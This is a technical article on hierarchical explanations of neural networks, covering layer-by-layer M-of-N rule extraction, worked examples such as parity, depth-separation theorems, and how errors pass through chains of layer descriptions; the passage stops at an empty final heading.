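# Hierarchical explanations of deep networks: explaining each layer in terms of the layer below

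## What it means to explain a layer by the layer below

A hierarchical explanation of a neural network is a chain of short descriptions, one for each layer, in which each description uses only the variables of the layer below. The top description gives the network's output in terms of the last hidden layer, the next gives that layer in terms of the one before it, and so on down to the inputs. A flat explanation describes the output directly in terms of the inputs. Hierarchical and flat explanations of the same network can give the same output for every input and still differ considerably in length and in what a reader can learn from them. Researchers have extracted explanations from trained networks since the late 1980s, at first from small networks and more recently from parts of image classifiers and language models.

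The phrase "hierarchical explanation" is also used for hierarchies that do not follow the network's layers, such as groupings of parts of the input. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) merges words into phrases ("very good", then "not very good") and scores each phrase's contribution to a prediction. *Hierarchical Symbolic Reasoning in Hyperbolic Space for Deep Discriminative Models* (2022) arranges symbols in a tree from fine to coarse.

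### Units, splits and rules

A feed-forward network passes numbers upward through a series of layers. The input layer holds the data for one case, such as the pixels of an image. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the values below it by weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer below, up to the output. The layers between input and output are called hidden, and the value of one unit in a hidden layer is a hidden variable, or latent variable. Work on large models often uses a direction across many units as the variable instead, and the idea of a chain applies in the same way.

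Each layer depends only on the one below, so the network is a composition of functions. With two hidden layers, the output is f3(f2(f1(x))). A hierarchical explanation provides a readable stand-in for each of f1, f2 and f3, whereas a flat explanation provides one stand-in for the whole composition.

The stand-ins may be formulas or sets of weighted links, but the early work used logical rules. These rules are built from true-or-false statements, while a network's units have numerical values, so a split is used to turn values into statements. A split is a threshold on a unit's value, and it yields a literal, which is a statement such as "unit 5 is above 0.3" or its negation. A rule has a body, which combines literals from one layer, and a head, which is a literal about a unit in the layer above.

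An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of the N literals in its body are true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, give the example 2-of-{X1, X2, not X3}, which holds if X1 and X2 are true, or if X3 is false and X1 or X2 is true. The rule is an "and" when M equals N and an "or" when M is 1.

An M-of-N rule resembles a network unit whose weights are all 1 or −1. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) therefore describes it as a "weightless perceptron", a perceptron being a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. A unit with unequal weights can compute something that no single M-of-N rule expresses. For example, a unit with weights 2, 0.6 and 0.6 and a threshold of 1 computes "x1, or both x2 and x3", which requires a chain of M-of-N rules. Two levels of rules are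 always enough, because any logical formula can be written as an "or" of several "and"s.

### A network with four inputs

Let x1, x2, x3 and x4 be true-or-false inputs, H1 and H2 the hidden variables and Y the output, and suppose that three rules describe the network exactly:

- H1 is 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}
- H2 is 1-of-{x3, not x4}
- Y is 2-of-{H1, H2}

These three lines are a hierarchical explanation. Substitution turns them into a flat one, by replacing H1 and H2 in the rule for Y with their own rules. Y requires both hidden variables. H1 can hold in three ways (x1 and x2, x1 and x3, x2 and x3) and H2 in two (x3, not x4), which makes six combinations. Three of the six are redundant: "x1 and x2 and x3", for example, adds nothing to "x1 and x3", and neither does "x1 and x3 and not x4". What remains is

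- Y is (x1 and x3) or (x2 and x3) or (x1 and x2 and not x4)

The two versions give the same answer on all sixteen possible inputs, true on seven and false on nine, but the flat one no longer contains H1 or H2. When x1, x2 and x4 are true and x3 is false, for example, Y is false in both versions. The flat rule shows only that none of its three conditions holds. The chain shows that H1 is true and H2 is false, so switching H2 on inside the network would make Y true, an intervention that the flat rule cannot represent.

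The flat rule also doesn't distinguish this network from others. A single unit with weights 2, 2, 3 and −1 on x1 to x4, which fires when the weighted sum reaches 4, gives the same sixteen outputs without a hidden layer. The chain is true only of the network with the hidden layer, although the flat rule describes both perfectly.

Which form is better therefore depends on the reader's purpose. The flat rule is more convenient for an auditor who wants to know which cases a network accepts, or whether x4 ever matters. Someone who wants to repair the network, or to judge whether it gets its answers in an acceptable way, needs an account of the steps. Odense gives the example of legal cases, where the reasoning behind a conclusion can matter as much as the conclusion, and where rules that reach the network's answers by different reasoning would mislead.

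### Length, fidelity and error

It is not obvious which version of the example is shorter. The complexity of an explanation is its length under some stated measure, and a plain count of literals gives seven for the chain and seven for the flat rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez count differently. They write each M-of-N rule out in full as an "or" of "and"s and take the length of the result, which is M × C(N, M), where C(N, M) is the number of ways to pick M things out of N. By that count H1 costs 6, H2 costs 2 and Y costs 2, ten in all, against seven for the flat rule. (In deeper networks the chain can be exponentially shorter.)

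To compare single rules, they then take the logarithm and divide it by the logarithm of the largest value possible for a unit with that many inputs, which gives a score from 0 to 1. With four inputs available, H1 scores 0.72 and H2 scores 0.28. But a compact rule isn't always readable, and Odense concedes that nobody is likely to understand a 37-of-106 rule.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation gives the same answer as the network. Both versions of the example have perfect fidelity. Extracted rules seldom do, and their measured fidelity then depends on where in the network one measures it. Suppose someone simplifies the rule for H1 to "x3" and leaves the other two rules alone. The new rule is wrong on four of the sixteen inputs: two where x3 is true and x1 and x2 are both false, and two where x3 is false and x1 and x2 are both true. Its local error, measured by giving the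 rule the network's true values from the layer below, is therefore 25%. The rule for Y still has a local error of zero.

When the chain runs by itself, the rule for Y receives the simplified H1, and the output is wrong on three inputs, an end-to-end error of 19%. The remaining mistake about H1 doesn't affect the output, because H2 is false on that input and keeps Y false whatever the value of H1. In other networks, small local errors can compound from one layer to the next, which Odense gives as one reason few people had tried layer-by-layer extraction on deep networks.

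Odense's stricter formal definition counts an input as a failure if any rule in the set is wrong on it, which again gives an error of 25% here. In a network with many units, this error can be very high even when each rule is accurate, so in practice Odense scores each rule separately and averages the results. The average for these three rules is 8%. The same set of rules therefore has an error of 25%, 19% or 8%, depending on the definition.

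Some authors also use "fidelity" for something weaker. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) compares the accuracy of the rules with that of the network. In one experiment with two classes, the network was right 96.3% of the time and the rules 94%, a ratio of nearly 98%. But if the two made their mistakes on different cases, they would disagree on almost 10% of all cases.

### Getting a chain out of a trained network

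The same work by Trieu and Son includes a small network in which the reader can follow every step of the extraction. The network computes "exclusive or", meaning the class is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. It has four units in the first hidden layer, two in the second, and continuous activations throughout.

Extraction starts at the top. A standard decision-tree program, C5.0, splits the training cases by class using the activations of the second hidden layer. The resulting rule is that the class is 0 when the first unit is at or below −0.372. The method then labels each training case by whether this condition holds and runs C5.0 again on the activations of the first hidden layer. The condition holds when the second unit in that layer is either at or below 0.223 or above 0.746. A last round describes these two conditions in terms of the inputs. One holds when both inputs are 0,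 and the other when both are 1. Substitution then gives the flat rule "class 0 when the inputs are equal".

This chain contains only two of the six hidden units, but the other four may still affect the output. The output unit receives input from both units of the second hidden layer, though C5.0 could separate the training cases using only one of them. A chain like this is built from real hidden variables, but it is still fitted to data, and its steps may be simpler than the computation the weights perform.

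Working downward guarantees that the rules fit together, because the literal that a lower rule explains is exactly the one the upper rule uses. Odense and d'Avila Garcez lose this guarantee because they study layers one at a time. They choose the split for the unit under study by how much it reveals about the network's output, and the splits for the units below by how much they reveal about that unit. The same unit can therefore have one threshold in the head of a rule and another in the body of a different rule. Odense warns that such rules do not compose. If the lower rule concludes "at least 0.5" and the upper rule requires "at least 0.7", a value of 0.6 satisfies the first but not the second.

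### Origins, and the sorting of methods

M-of-N extraction goes back to Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). They translated a set of expert rules into a network, with units for the concepts in the rules, trained it on examples, and extracted the corrected rules. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, from 57 consecutive nucleotides. The extracted rules have two levels. A sequence is a promoter if "minus 10" and "minus 35" both hold, and each of these is a hidden unit with its own rules over positions in the DNA.

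To find such rules, Towell and Shavlik grouped the links into each unit by similar weight and gave every link the average weight of its group. They then removed groups that could not affect whether the unit fires, retuned the biases and wrote out what was left as rules. In their example, a unit has four links of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. The weak links never affect whether it fires, so the unit becomes a 2-of-3 rule over the three strong links.

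The other task involved splice junctions, the borders of the stretches of DNA that cells cut out when they make proteins. The rules matched the network's answers on 93% of the training cases overall, but the match was 95% where the network was right and only 31% where it was wrong, so the rules would have been little help in understanding the network's mistakes.

The expert rules gave the hidden units in these networks their names, and Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training left the meanings more or less intact. Hidden units in ordinary networks have no names, which Towell and Shavlik give as the reason Saito and Nakano, in 1988, used rules that related inputs directly to outputs. Even with a limit of four conditions per rule, Saito and Nakano ended up with more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe a deeper difficulty, which is that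 a concept may be a pattern across many hidden units, in which case no single unit has a meaning to name.

By the mid-1990s, there were enough extraction methods to need a classification. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the one the field still uses. Decompositional methods work from the network's internal units and weights, as Towell and Shavlik's does. Pedagogical methods use only the network's input-output behaviour. For example, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) describes a method that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree to imitate its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two.

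This division is based on where a method gets its evidence, which only partly determines the form of its explanations. A method that uses only inputs and outputs has no hidden variables to put in its rules, so its explanations are flat. If a method uses the hidden layers, its explanations can be flat or layered. ECLAIRE, which Trieu and Son test their own system against, uses the hidden layers but produces rules that go straight from inputs to a class. DeepRED builds its rules layer by layer but merges them at the end.

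Researchers have recently disagreed about whether explaining a network layer by layer is worth the effort. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) abandons layer-by-layer extraction and substitution because it scales badly, and instead picks out the units within a given layer that matter most for each class. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) objects to training a network first and approximating it with rules afterwards, arguing that the rules never fully match the network. It proposes a network that can be read directly as a logical formula. The reading is exact if all the units meet a certain condition; otherwise, the method measures how far the formula departs from the network.

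## When a hierarchical explanation is shorter than a flat one

In the four-input example, the chain and the flat rule both had seven literals, but for some functions the flat rule is far longer. The standard example is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits in a string are on. For two bits, parity is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is also used to test layer-by-layer methods such as DeepRED.

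### Parity with eight bits

Suppose a network computes the parity of eight bits, and a flat explanation is a list of conjunctions ("and"s of literals), any one of which makes the output true. Half of the 256 possible inputs have an odd number of 1s, so the obvious list has 128 rules, one for each of these inputs. Each rule has 8 literals, for a total of 1,024.

No shorter list is exact. If a rule fires on some input but leaves out one of the eight bits, it still fires when that bit is flipped. The flip changes the parity, so the list is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every usable rule must therefore mention all eight bits, which means it fires on exactly one input, and the 128 odd inputs need 128 rules. A list with 64 of those rules agrees with parity on only 75% of inputs.

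A hierarchical explanation can take the bits in pairs. Four hidden variables give the XOR of bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and so on. Two more give the XORs of pairs of those four, and the output is the XOR of the last two. Each XOR needs two rules of two literals ("a and not b", "b and not a"), so the seven XORs need 14 rules and 28 literals. In general, n bits need n × 2^(n−1) literals in the flat list and 4(n−1) in the tree. Both need 4 literals for two bits, but for sixteen bits the flat list needs 524,288 and the tree needs 60.

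Beck and Fürnkranz (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, instead add one bit at a time, which takes the same number of rules but more layers. They stress that layers don't let rules express anything new. Layers only make a set of rules shorter and perhaps easier to learn. In their experiments, deep rule networks outperformed shallow ones trained with the same simple algorithm.

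The size of the saving depends on the kind of rule allowed. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that a network with a single small hidden layer can compute parity. Its first hidden unit fires when at least one bit is on, its second when at least two are on, and so on, and the output adds up the units with alternating signs. With five bits on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For eight bits, these units are M-of-N rules, from 1-of-8 to 8-of-8. Eldan and Shamir cite a 1986 report that backpropagation, the usual training method, produced this structure. A faithful explanation of such a network would consist of these counting rules and not the XOR tree, which has fewer literals but describes a different network.

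Håstad proved in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* that if the rules contain only "and", "or" and "not", circuits with any fixed number of layers need a number of gates that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits.

### The cost of removing layers

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick call results of this kind "no-flattening theorems" in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016). They define a network's flattening cost as the number of neurons in the smallest network with fewer layers that approximates it within a chosen error, divided by the number in the original. A no-flattening theorem shows that this ratio is above 1 for some class of functions.

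Their own theorem is about multiplying n inputs. With one hidden layer and a generic smooth activation function, the minimum is 2^n neurons. A deep network can multiply the inputs in pairs, using four neurons per multiplication and so about 4n in total. For 32 inputs, the deep network needs about 128 neurons and the shallow one needs 4,294,967,296. The theorem counts a network as approximating the product if its Taylor expansion matches the product up to terms of degree n. Scaling the inputs down then gives any desired accuracy. Rolnick and Tegmark, in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017), extended the result to broader classes of polynomials. They also gave evidence that with k hidden layers the number of neurons needed grows exponentially in n^(1/k), so even a few extra layers greatly reduce it.

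Eldan and Shamir proved that a single extra layer can matter this much for nearly all activation functions in use, even with no limit on the size of the weights. For every large enough number of inputs d, they construct a function and a probability distribution over inputs. A network with two hidden layers can compute the function with a width proportional to d^4.75, while a network with one hidden layer has an expected squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d. The function depends approximately only on the input's distance from the origin. The deeper network can square each input in its first hidden layer, add up the squares, and apply a function to the sum in its second.

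*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) compares deep and shallow networks of ReLUs, units that output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. For every positive whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate closely. Their outputs differ by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1.

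The proof works by counting oscillations. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 has one peak. Each time the function is applied again to its own output, the number of peaks doubles, whereas extra units in the same layer only add to that number. Telgarsky's theorem also covers decision trees, a common form of flat explanation. For k = 3, the deep network has 93 units, and a decision tree with 134 million nodes still differs from it by 1/64 on average.

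The result closest to rule extraction is about threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum of true-or-false inputs with a threshold. If all the weights are 1, the gate is an M-of-N rule. Håstad and Goldmann, in *On the Power of Small-Depth Threshold Circuits*, study a function defined by a tree with k alternating layers of "and" and "or" gates. Each gate has N inputs in the top and bottom layers and N² in the layers between. They proved that a monotone threshold circuit, which has positive weights and no negated inputs, needs at least 2^(cN) gates to compute this function with k − 1 layers, for some constant c above zero and all large enough N. Without the monotone restriction, three layers are enough for every k, and the number of gates grows far more slowly.

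Another of their theorems allows negation but limits the length of the bottom rules. The inputs come in n groups of s + 1, and the output is true when an odd number of groups are entirely on. Explaining this function with three levels of M-of-N rules, with at most s literals in each bottom rule, takes a number of rules exponential in n/(s × 4^s). Allowing one more literal avoids this growth, because each bottom rule can then check a whole group, and the two levels above can count groups as in the parity network. Short rules are easier to read individually, but requiring them can make the whole explanation too long to read unless it also gets more layers.

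### From a smaller network to an easier explanation

The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) cites the theorems of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir as solid justification for deep architectures. But a hierarchical explanation isn't necessarily easier to understand just because a deep network needs fewer units.

The theorems are about particular functions, and Telgarsky notes that the main theorem gives only one for each k. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick give a reason to expect layered structure more widely: natural data are generated in steps. In their toy example, "cat or dog" determines an animal's shape and colouring, which determine an image, which is then moved, scaled and set against a background. They prove that when each step depends only on the one before, the best possible inference can work back through the steps one at a time.

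But this describes an ideal classifier, and a trained network may not have learned those steps. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick themselves cite image-classification tasks on which deeper networks were no better. Odense found no clear relationship between a layer's depth and the complexity of its rules, although the final layer was usually much simpler than the rest.

Several of the functions in the theorems have short flat descriptions in ordinary language, such as "an odd number of bits are on", "the product of the inputs" or "a zigzag with a thousand teeth". They are hard to flatten only if the flat description must be written as conjunctions, decision trees or a single layer of neurons. Håstad and Goldmann's tree of "and"s and "or"s is a better example for someone defending hierarchical explanations, since it has no obvious short flat description in ordinary language.

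How much a short rule explains also depends on what its hidden variables mean. In the parity tree, each one has a plain meaning, such as "an odd number of bits 1 to 4 are on". In a trained network, a rule may be as short as "H17 and not H42" and still explain very little. A reader can substitute the rules for H17 and H42, and continue down to the inputs, but this brings back the length that the layers saved.

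Experiments with human readers only partly support the layered form. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to use sets of rules to predict or check recommendations of food or medicine for imaginary aliens. In some versions, a recurring condition had its own name and definition, and in others the rules repeated it in full. People were about 8 seconds faster with the repeated conditions in the food task and 13 seconds faster in the medicine task, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. Each additional concept, named or not, added about six seconds, compared with about one second for an additional line of rules. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. However, each named concept came up only twice, so naming it saved little text. The result could easily be different with 128 rules to search.

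In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim argue that layered parity rules are much easier to understand than flat ones, but say they know of no psychological work supporting this. The closest evidence they cite is a small study by Schmid and colleagues, who timed people answering questions about family trees using short logic programs. The study partly confirmed that layered programs are easier to understand when the layers make them shorter, but meaningful names for the intermediate concepts did not consistently speed people up.

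Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported in 2018 that people understood programs less well when concepts were unnamed and when the program was more complex. Even if names turn out to matter little in family trees, hidden units are harder to understand without them. A reader can work out that an unnamed relation means "grandparent" from its definition, but is unlikely to work out what a threshold on a weighted sum of fifty other units means.

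### When the flat explanation is shorter

Depth-separation theorems compare the best deep network for a function with the best shallow one. But a hierarchical explanation has to use the hidden variables of the network being explained, which may not be the best deep network for its function. If a large network computes a simple function, the flat explanation can be far shorter than the hierarchical one.

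Suppose H1 is "x1 and x2", H2 is "x1 and not x2", and Y is "H1 or H2". The chain has six literals, while the flat explanation, "Y is x1", has one. Redundancy can make this gap arbitrarily large. If a network has 100 hidden units that all copy x1 and an output that takes their majority vote, the chain has 200 literals and the flat explanation still has one. The chain is still useful because it shows that losing any one hidden unit wouldn't change the output.

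Linear networks, whose units only output weighted sums of their inputs, are an extreme case. As Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick point out, multiplying the weight matrices together removes every hidden unit without changing the output. Flattening adds no neurons but can add many weights. A linear network with 1,000 inputs, 10 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has 20,000 weights, while the flattened version will generally have a million. With 800 hidden units, the layered version has 1.6 million weights, so the flat one is shorter. The fast Fourier transform, a layered method for splitting a signal into frequencies, needs on the order of n log n weights, while the flat version needs n².

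### How the choice of measure changes the result

The written-out count that Odense and d'Avila Garcez use, M × C(N, M), is the length of the shortest "or" of "and"s equivalent to an M-of-N rule. For a unit with n inputs available, their normalised score is

log(M × C(N, M)) / log(K × C(n, K)), where K is (n + 1)/2, rounded up.

Taking logarithms shrinks the differences between rules. With 25 inputs available, a 5-of-13 rule has a count of 6,435 and a score of 0.49, while a 3-of-4 rule has a count of 12 and a score of 0.14.

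Dividing by the largest possible value makes scores from layers of different widths hard to compare. The 2-of-3 rule that scored 0.72 with four inputs available would score 0.02 with 128, though the rule is no easier to read. Adding the scores also doesn't give the length of a chain. The scores are useful for choosing among rules for one unit, but not for comparing a whole chain with a flat explanation.

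That comparison requires a total, and the available totals differ. The table gives three of them for eight-bit parity. The counting version has eight rules, from 1-of-8 to 8-of-8, plus four rules for the output ("at least 1 but not at least 2", "at least 3 but not at least 4", and so on).

| Explanation | Rules | Literals | Literals with M-of-N rules written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
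| Tree of XORs | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| Counting rules | 12 | 72 | 1,032 |

The counting version has the fewest rules of the three. It has more literals than the tree but far fewer than the flat list. When written out, it is slightly longer than the flat list. The written-out count seems to overstate its length here, because most readers would take "at least 4 of these 8" as a single idea rather than expand it into 70 conjunctions. Counting rules understates length in other cases, since a rule with 500 literals counts the same as a rule with one.

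Description length is the number of bits needed to write an explanation in a fixed code. Odense presents the written-out count as a measure of this kind, with "or"s of "and"s as the language. The analogy is with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Changing the language changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which hardly matters for very long objects but can decide which of two explanations is shorter when they are only a few lines long.

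Naming hidden variables takes extra bits, for example. In the four-input example, a literal in the flat rule is one of eight possibilities (four inputs, each plain or negated), which takes 3 bits. A literal in the chain can also be a hidden variable, so it is one of twelve possibilities, which takes 4 bits. Both explanations have seven literals, so the flat rule takes 21 bits and the chain takes 28, before counting the marks that separate one rule from the next.

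For eight-bit parity, the same method gives 4,096 bits for the flat list and 140 for the tree. But a table of the 256 answers is also a flat explanation, and it takes only 256 bits. In a code that has a symbol for "an odd number of inputs are on", the flat explanation is a single symbol, and the tree is longer.

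## How errors pass from layer to layer

A chain of descriptions can go wrong in more places than a flat rule. Each description takes the output of the one below as its input, including any mistakes, so the whole chain can give poor answers even when each description looks accurate on its own. The damage depends on the size of the local errors and on how the layers above change them.

### A bound for true-or-false variables

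Suppose every variable is true or false. Let hₖ be the network's values in layer k, with h₀ as the input, and let gₖ be the description of layer k. The local test applies gₖ to the network's actual values hₖ₋₁ and compares the result with hₖ. Let eₖ be the share of inputs on which gₖ gets at least one variable wrong in this test. When the descriptions run as a chain, g₁ still receives h₀, but each later description receives the output of the one before it: c₁ = g₁(h₀), c₂ = g₂(c₁), and so on.

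The end-to-end error is at most the sum of the eₖ over all layers, even if the errors are not independent. The proof is by induction. At the input, the chain and the network agree. Suppose the chain's values in layer k − 1 contain a mistake on at most a fraction e₁ + … + eₖ₋₁ of the inputs. On all other inputs, gₖ receives the true values, so it can fail only where it also fails the local test, which happens on at most a fraction eₖ of the inputs. Adding the two fractions gives the bound for layer k.

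In the four-input example, simplifying the rule for H1 to "x3" gave a local error of 25% in the hidden layer and zero at the output. The bound on the end-to-end error is therefore 25%, and the actual error was 19%.

The bound soon becomes useless for wide layers. If a layer has 100 units and each description is wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of the rest, the layer is right on only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of inputs. Its eₖ is then 63%, and two such layers give a bound of 127%, which is uninformative. Without independence, eₖ could be anything from 1%, if all the descriptions fail on the same inputs, to 100%, if they all fail on different ones. Guaranteeing an end-to-end error of at most 5% over ten such layers, however the failures overlap, would require each description to be wrong on at most one input in 20,000.

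The bound is so weak because it counts the whole layer as wrong whenever a single variable is wrong. In the earlier example, 100 hidden units all copy x1 and the output takes their majority vote. If each hidden unit's description is wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, at least one is wrong on 63% of inputs. But the vote is wrong only if at least 50 descriptions are wrong on the same input, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^70.

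For the eight-bit parity tree, the same bound is nearly exact. An XOR's output changes whenever exactly one of its two inputs changes, so a mistake anywhere in the tree reaches the final output unless another mistake cancels it. If each of the seven XORs is wrong at random on 1% of inputs, the final output is wrong whenever an odd number of them fail, which happens on 6.6% of inputs, compared with the bound of 3.9% + 2.0% + 1.0% = 6.9%.

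### Rules that amplify errors and rules that damp them

Most M-of-N rules fall between these extremes, and the same rule can amplify errors on some inputs and damp them on others. For example, suppose each of the six literals in a 3-of-6 rule flips independently with a probability of 5%.

When exactly three literals are true, the rule fires with nothing to spare. Let a be the number of true literals that flip to false and b the number of false ones that flip to true. The rule stops firing if a is greater than b. For three literals, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three flips are 0.8574, 0.1354, 0.0071 and 0.0001, so the sum is:

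- a = 1 and b = 0: 0.1354 × 0.8574 = 0.1161
- a = 2 and b at most 1: 0.0071 × 0.9928 = 0.0071
- a = 3 and b at most 2: 0.0001

The total is 0.123, so an error rate of 5% in the literals becomes about 12% in the output.

When five literals are true, the rule has two to spare. It stops firing only if at least three of the five flip and the sixth stays false (0.00116 × 0.95 = 0.0011), or if at least four flip and the sixth becomes true, which adds almost nothing. The output error is about 0.1%. The same method gives the other cases:

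| True literals, out of six | Correct output | Chance that the output flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | 0.2% |
| 1 | false | 2.2% |
| 2 | false | 16.9% |
| 3 | true | 12.3% |
| 4 | true | 1.3% |
| 5 | true | 0.1% |
| 6 | true | 0.01% |

If all 64 combinations of the literals are equally common, the average is 8.3%, so the rule amplifies errors overall. It would reduce them in a network where the literals are usually nearly all true or nearly all false.

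These figures depend heavily on the literals flipping independently. Suppose instead that all six flip together on 5% of inputs. If three literals are true, three are also true after the flip, so the output never changes. If five are true, only one is true after the flip, so the output is wrong 5% of the time. This reverses which case is safe and which is dangerous, although each literal has the same error rate as before.

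### Continuous values

For continuous values, how much an error can grow in a layer depends on how far the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its maximum stretch factor. If the constant is 2, inputs that are 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.2 apart.

Take a network f3(f2(f1(x))) and replace its layers with their descriptions one at a time, from the top:

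- f3(f2(f1(x))) becomes g3(f2(f1(x))). The output moves by at most d3, the largest local error of g3.
- g3(f2(f1(x))) becomes g3(g2(f1(x))). The value below g3 moves by at most d2, and g3 stretches this by at most its Lipschitz constant K3.
- g3(g2(f1(x))) becomes g3(g2(g1(x))). The change is at most d1, stretched by K2 and then by K3.

The end-to-end error is therefore at most d3 + K3 × d2 + K3 × K2 × d1. In general, each layer contributes to this bound its local error times the product of the constants of the layers above it. This is a telescoping argument, because the intermediate versions cancel and leave only the two ends.

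The constants matter far more than the number of layers. With ten layers and a local error of 0.01 in each, the bound is 10.23 if every constant is 2, 0.1 if every constant is 1, and just under 0.02 if every constant is 0.5.

In this version of the bound, the local errors are errors on the network's true values, and the constants are those of the descriptions. Replacing the layers from the bottom up gives another valid version, which uses the constants of the network's own layers but requires each local error to be measured on the values the chain produces. Combining errors on true values with the network's constants isn't valid. For example, suppose a unit always has the value 0 or 1 and the next layer copies it, with a constant of 1. The description "1 if the value is above 0.95, otherwise 0" has no error on true values. But if the description below gives it 0.9 instead of 1, it outputs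 0, so an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar trap among six small test cases for measures of explanation quality. A middle variable can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the system only ever produces 0 and 2. The output switches on when this variable reaches 2, but in a faulty explanation it switches on at 1. No natural input reveals the difference. But in a chain, a mistake lower down could easily produce a 1.

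The telescoping bound doesn't help with splits, because a split jumps from false to true over an arbitrarily small distance and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. A chain of rules needs the true-or-false bound instead. Even for smooth layers, the product of Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the error. If one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4, but the two layers together leave both coordinates unchanged.

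### Where local errors come from

Odense distinguishes three sources of error in an extracted rule. Compression error comes from replacing continuous values with a few discrete ones. Complexity error comes from limiting how complex the rule may be. Structural error comes from the extraction algorithm, which may consider only certain kinds of rule or fail to find the best one.

Compression error limits how accurate any rule can be. Suppose a unit fires when a + b is at least 1, where a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each is turned into a literal by a split at 0.5. The pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3) give the same literals, but the unit fires only on the first. Half of all cases have one literal true and the other false, and the unit fires on half of those, so any rule over these literals is wrong at least 25% of the time. With ten equal intervals for each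 input, the minimum error drops to 5%, but rules can now use 18 thresholds instead of two. Odense notes that finer splits reduce compression error but add variables, which can increase complexity error.

The other two sources of error appeared in earlier examples. Shortening the rule for H1 to "x3" produced a complexity error of 25%. The unit that computes "x1, or both x2 and x3" produces a structural error if the method allows only one M-of-N rule, since the best such rule is wrong on one input in eight. Odense concedes that the boundary between the two isn't sharp, because both come from excluding possible rules. But Odense is most interested in complexity error and regards it as a property of the network itself, whereas the other kinds of error depend on the chosen representation and algorithm.

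A chain can also produce errors when two linked rules each have a local error of zero, if a unit's split as the output of the lower rule differs from its split as an input to the upper rule. With Odense's splits of 0.5 and 0.7, and a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the upper rule receives the wrong literal on 20% of inputs. The true-or-false bound then needs an extra term for each such unit, equal to the share of inputs on which the unit's value falls between its two splits.

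Odense therefore requires each unit to have the same threshold in both roles. This can reduce accuracy, because the threshold that is easiest to describe in terms of the layer below may not be the one that matters most in the layer above. The alternative is to treat "at least 0.5" and "at least 0.7" as separate literals, each with its own rule, which produces more rules. Trieu and Son's downward method allows this, which is why one hidden unit in their XOR example has two thresholds.

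Once the splits match, the rules can be applied layer by layer from the bottom up. In Odense's scheme, a variable counts as false unless some rule makes it true. A missing rule can therefore make a variable wrongly false, but it can't directly make one wrongly true. If H1 is wrongly false, though, a rule in a higher layer that contains "not H1" can make another variable wrongly true.

### Right answers from wrong steps

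Local errors alone don't determine the end-to-end error. The majority vote and the parity tree both had a local error of 1% per unit, but the end-to-end error was practically zero for the vote and 6.6% for the tree. Errors can also cancel completely. In another test case from Méloux and colleagues, the true system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the faulty explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. For x = 3, the true values are m = 6 and z = 9. The explanation gives m = 9, and its formula for z then gives 9, which is correct. Given the true value m = 6, that formula gives 7. Both steps therefore fail their local tests, even though the explanation's final output is correct for every x.

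Someone who only wants to predict the output could accept this explanation, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to change m, because setting m to 6 inside the system gives 9, not 7. A hierarchical explanation therefore needs to be tested both layer by layer and end to end, because a low error in one test doesn't guarantee a low error in the other.

Some tests that intervene on a network, such as the commonly used interchange intervention accuracy, still measure only its output. For this test, a researcher copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the corresponding change in the explanation, and checks whether the network and the explanation give the same output. Méloux and colleagues point out that even a perfect score doesn't show that the intermediate variables are right.

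The units that an explanation leaves out need testing too. In another example from Méloux and colleagues, the explanation is that X determines M and M determines Y. In the faulty version, a hidden backup path also makes Y true whenever exactly one of two omitted variables is true. The explanation fails only when someone varies those two variables. Across ten simulated systems and more than thirty measures, they found that only causal measures reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if those measures included interventions on omitted variables. This matters for extracted rules, which often mention only a few of a layer's units.

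### Approximate causal abstraction

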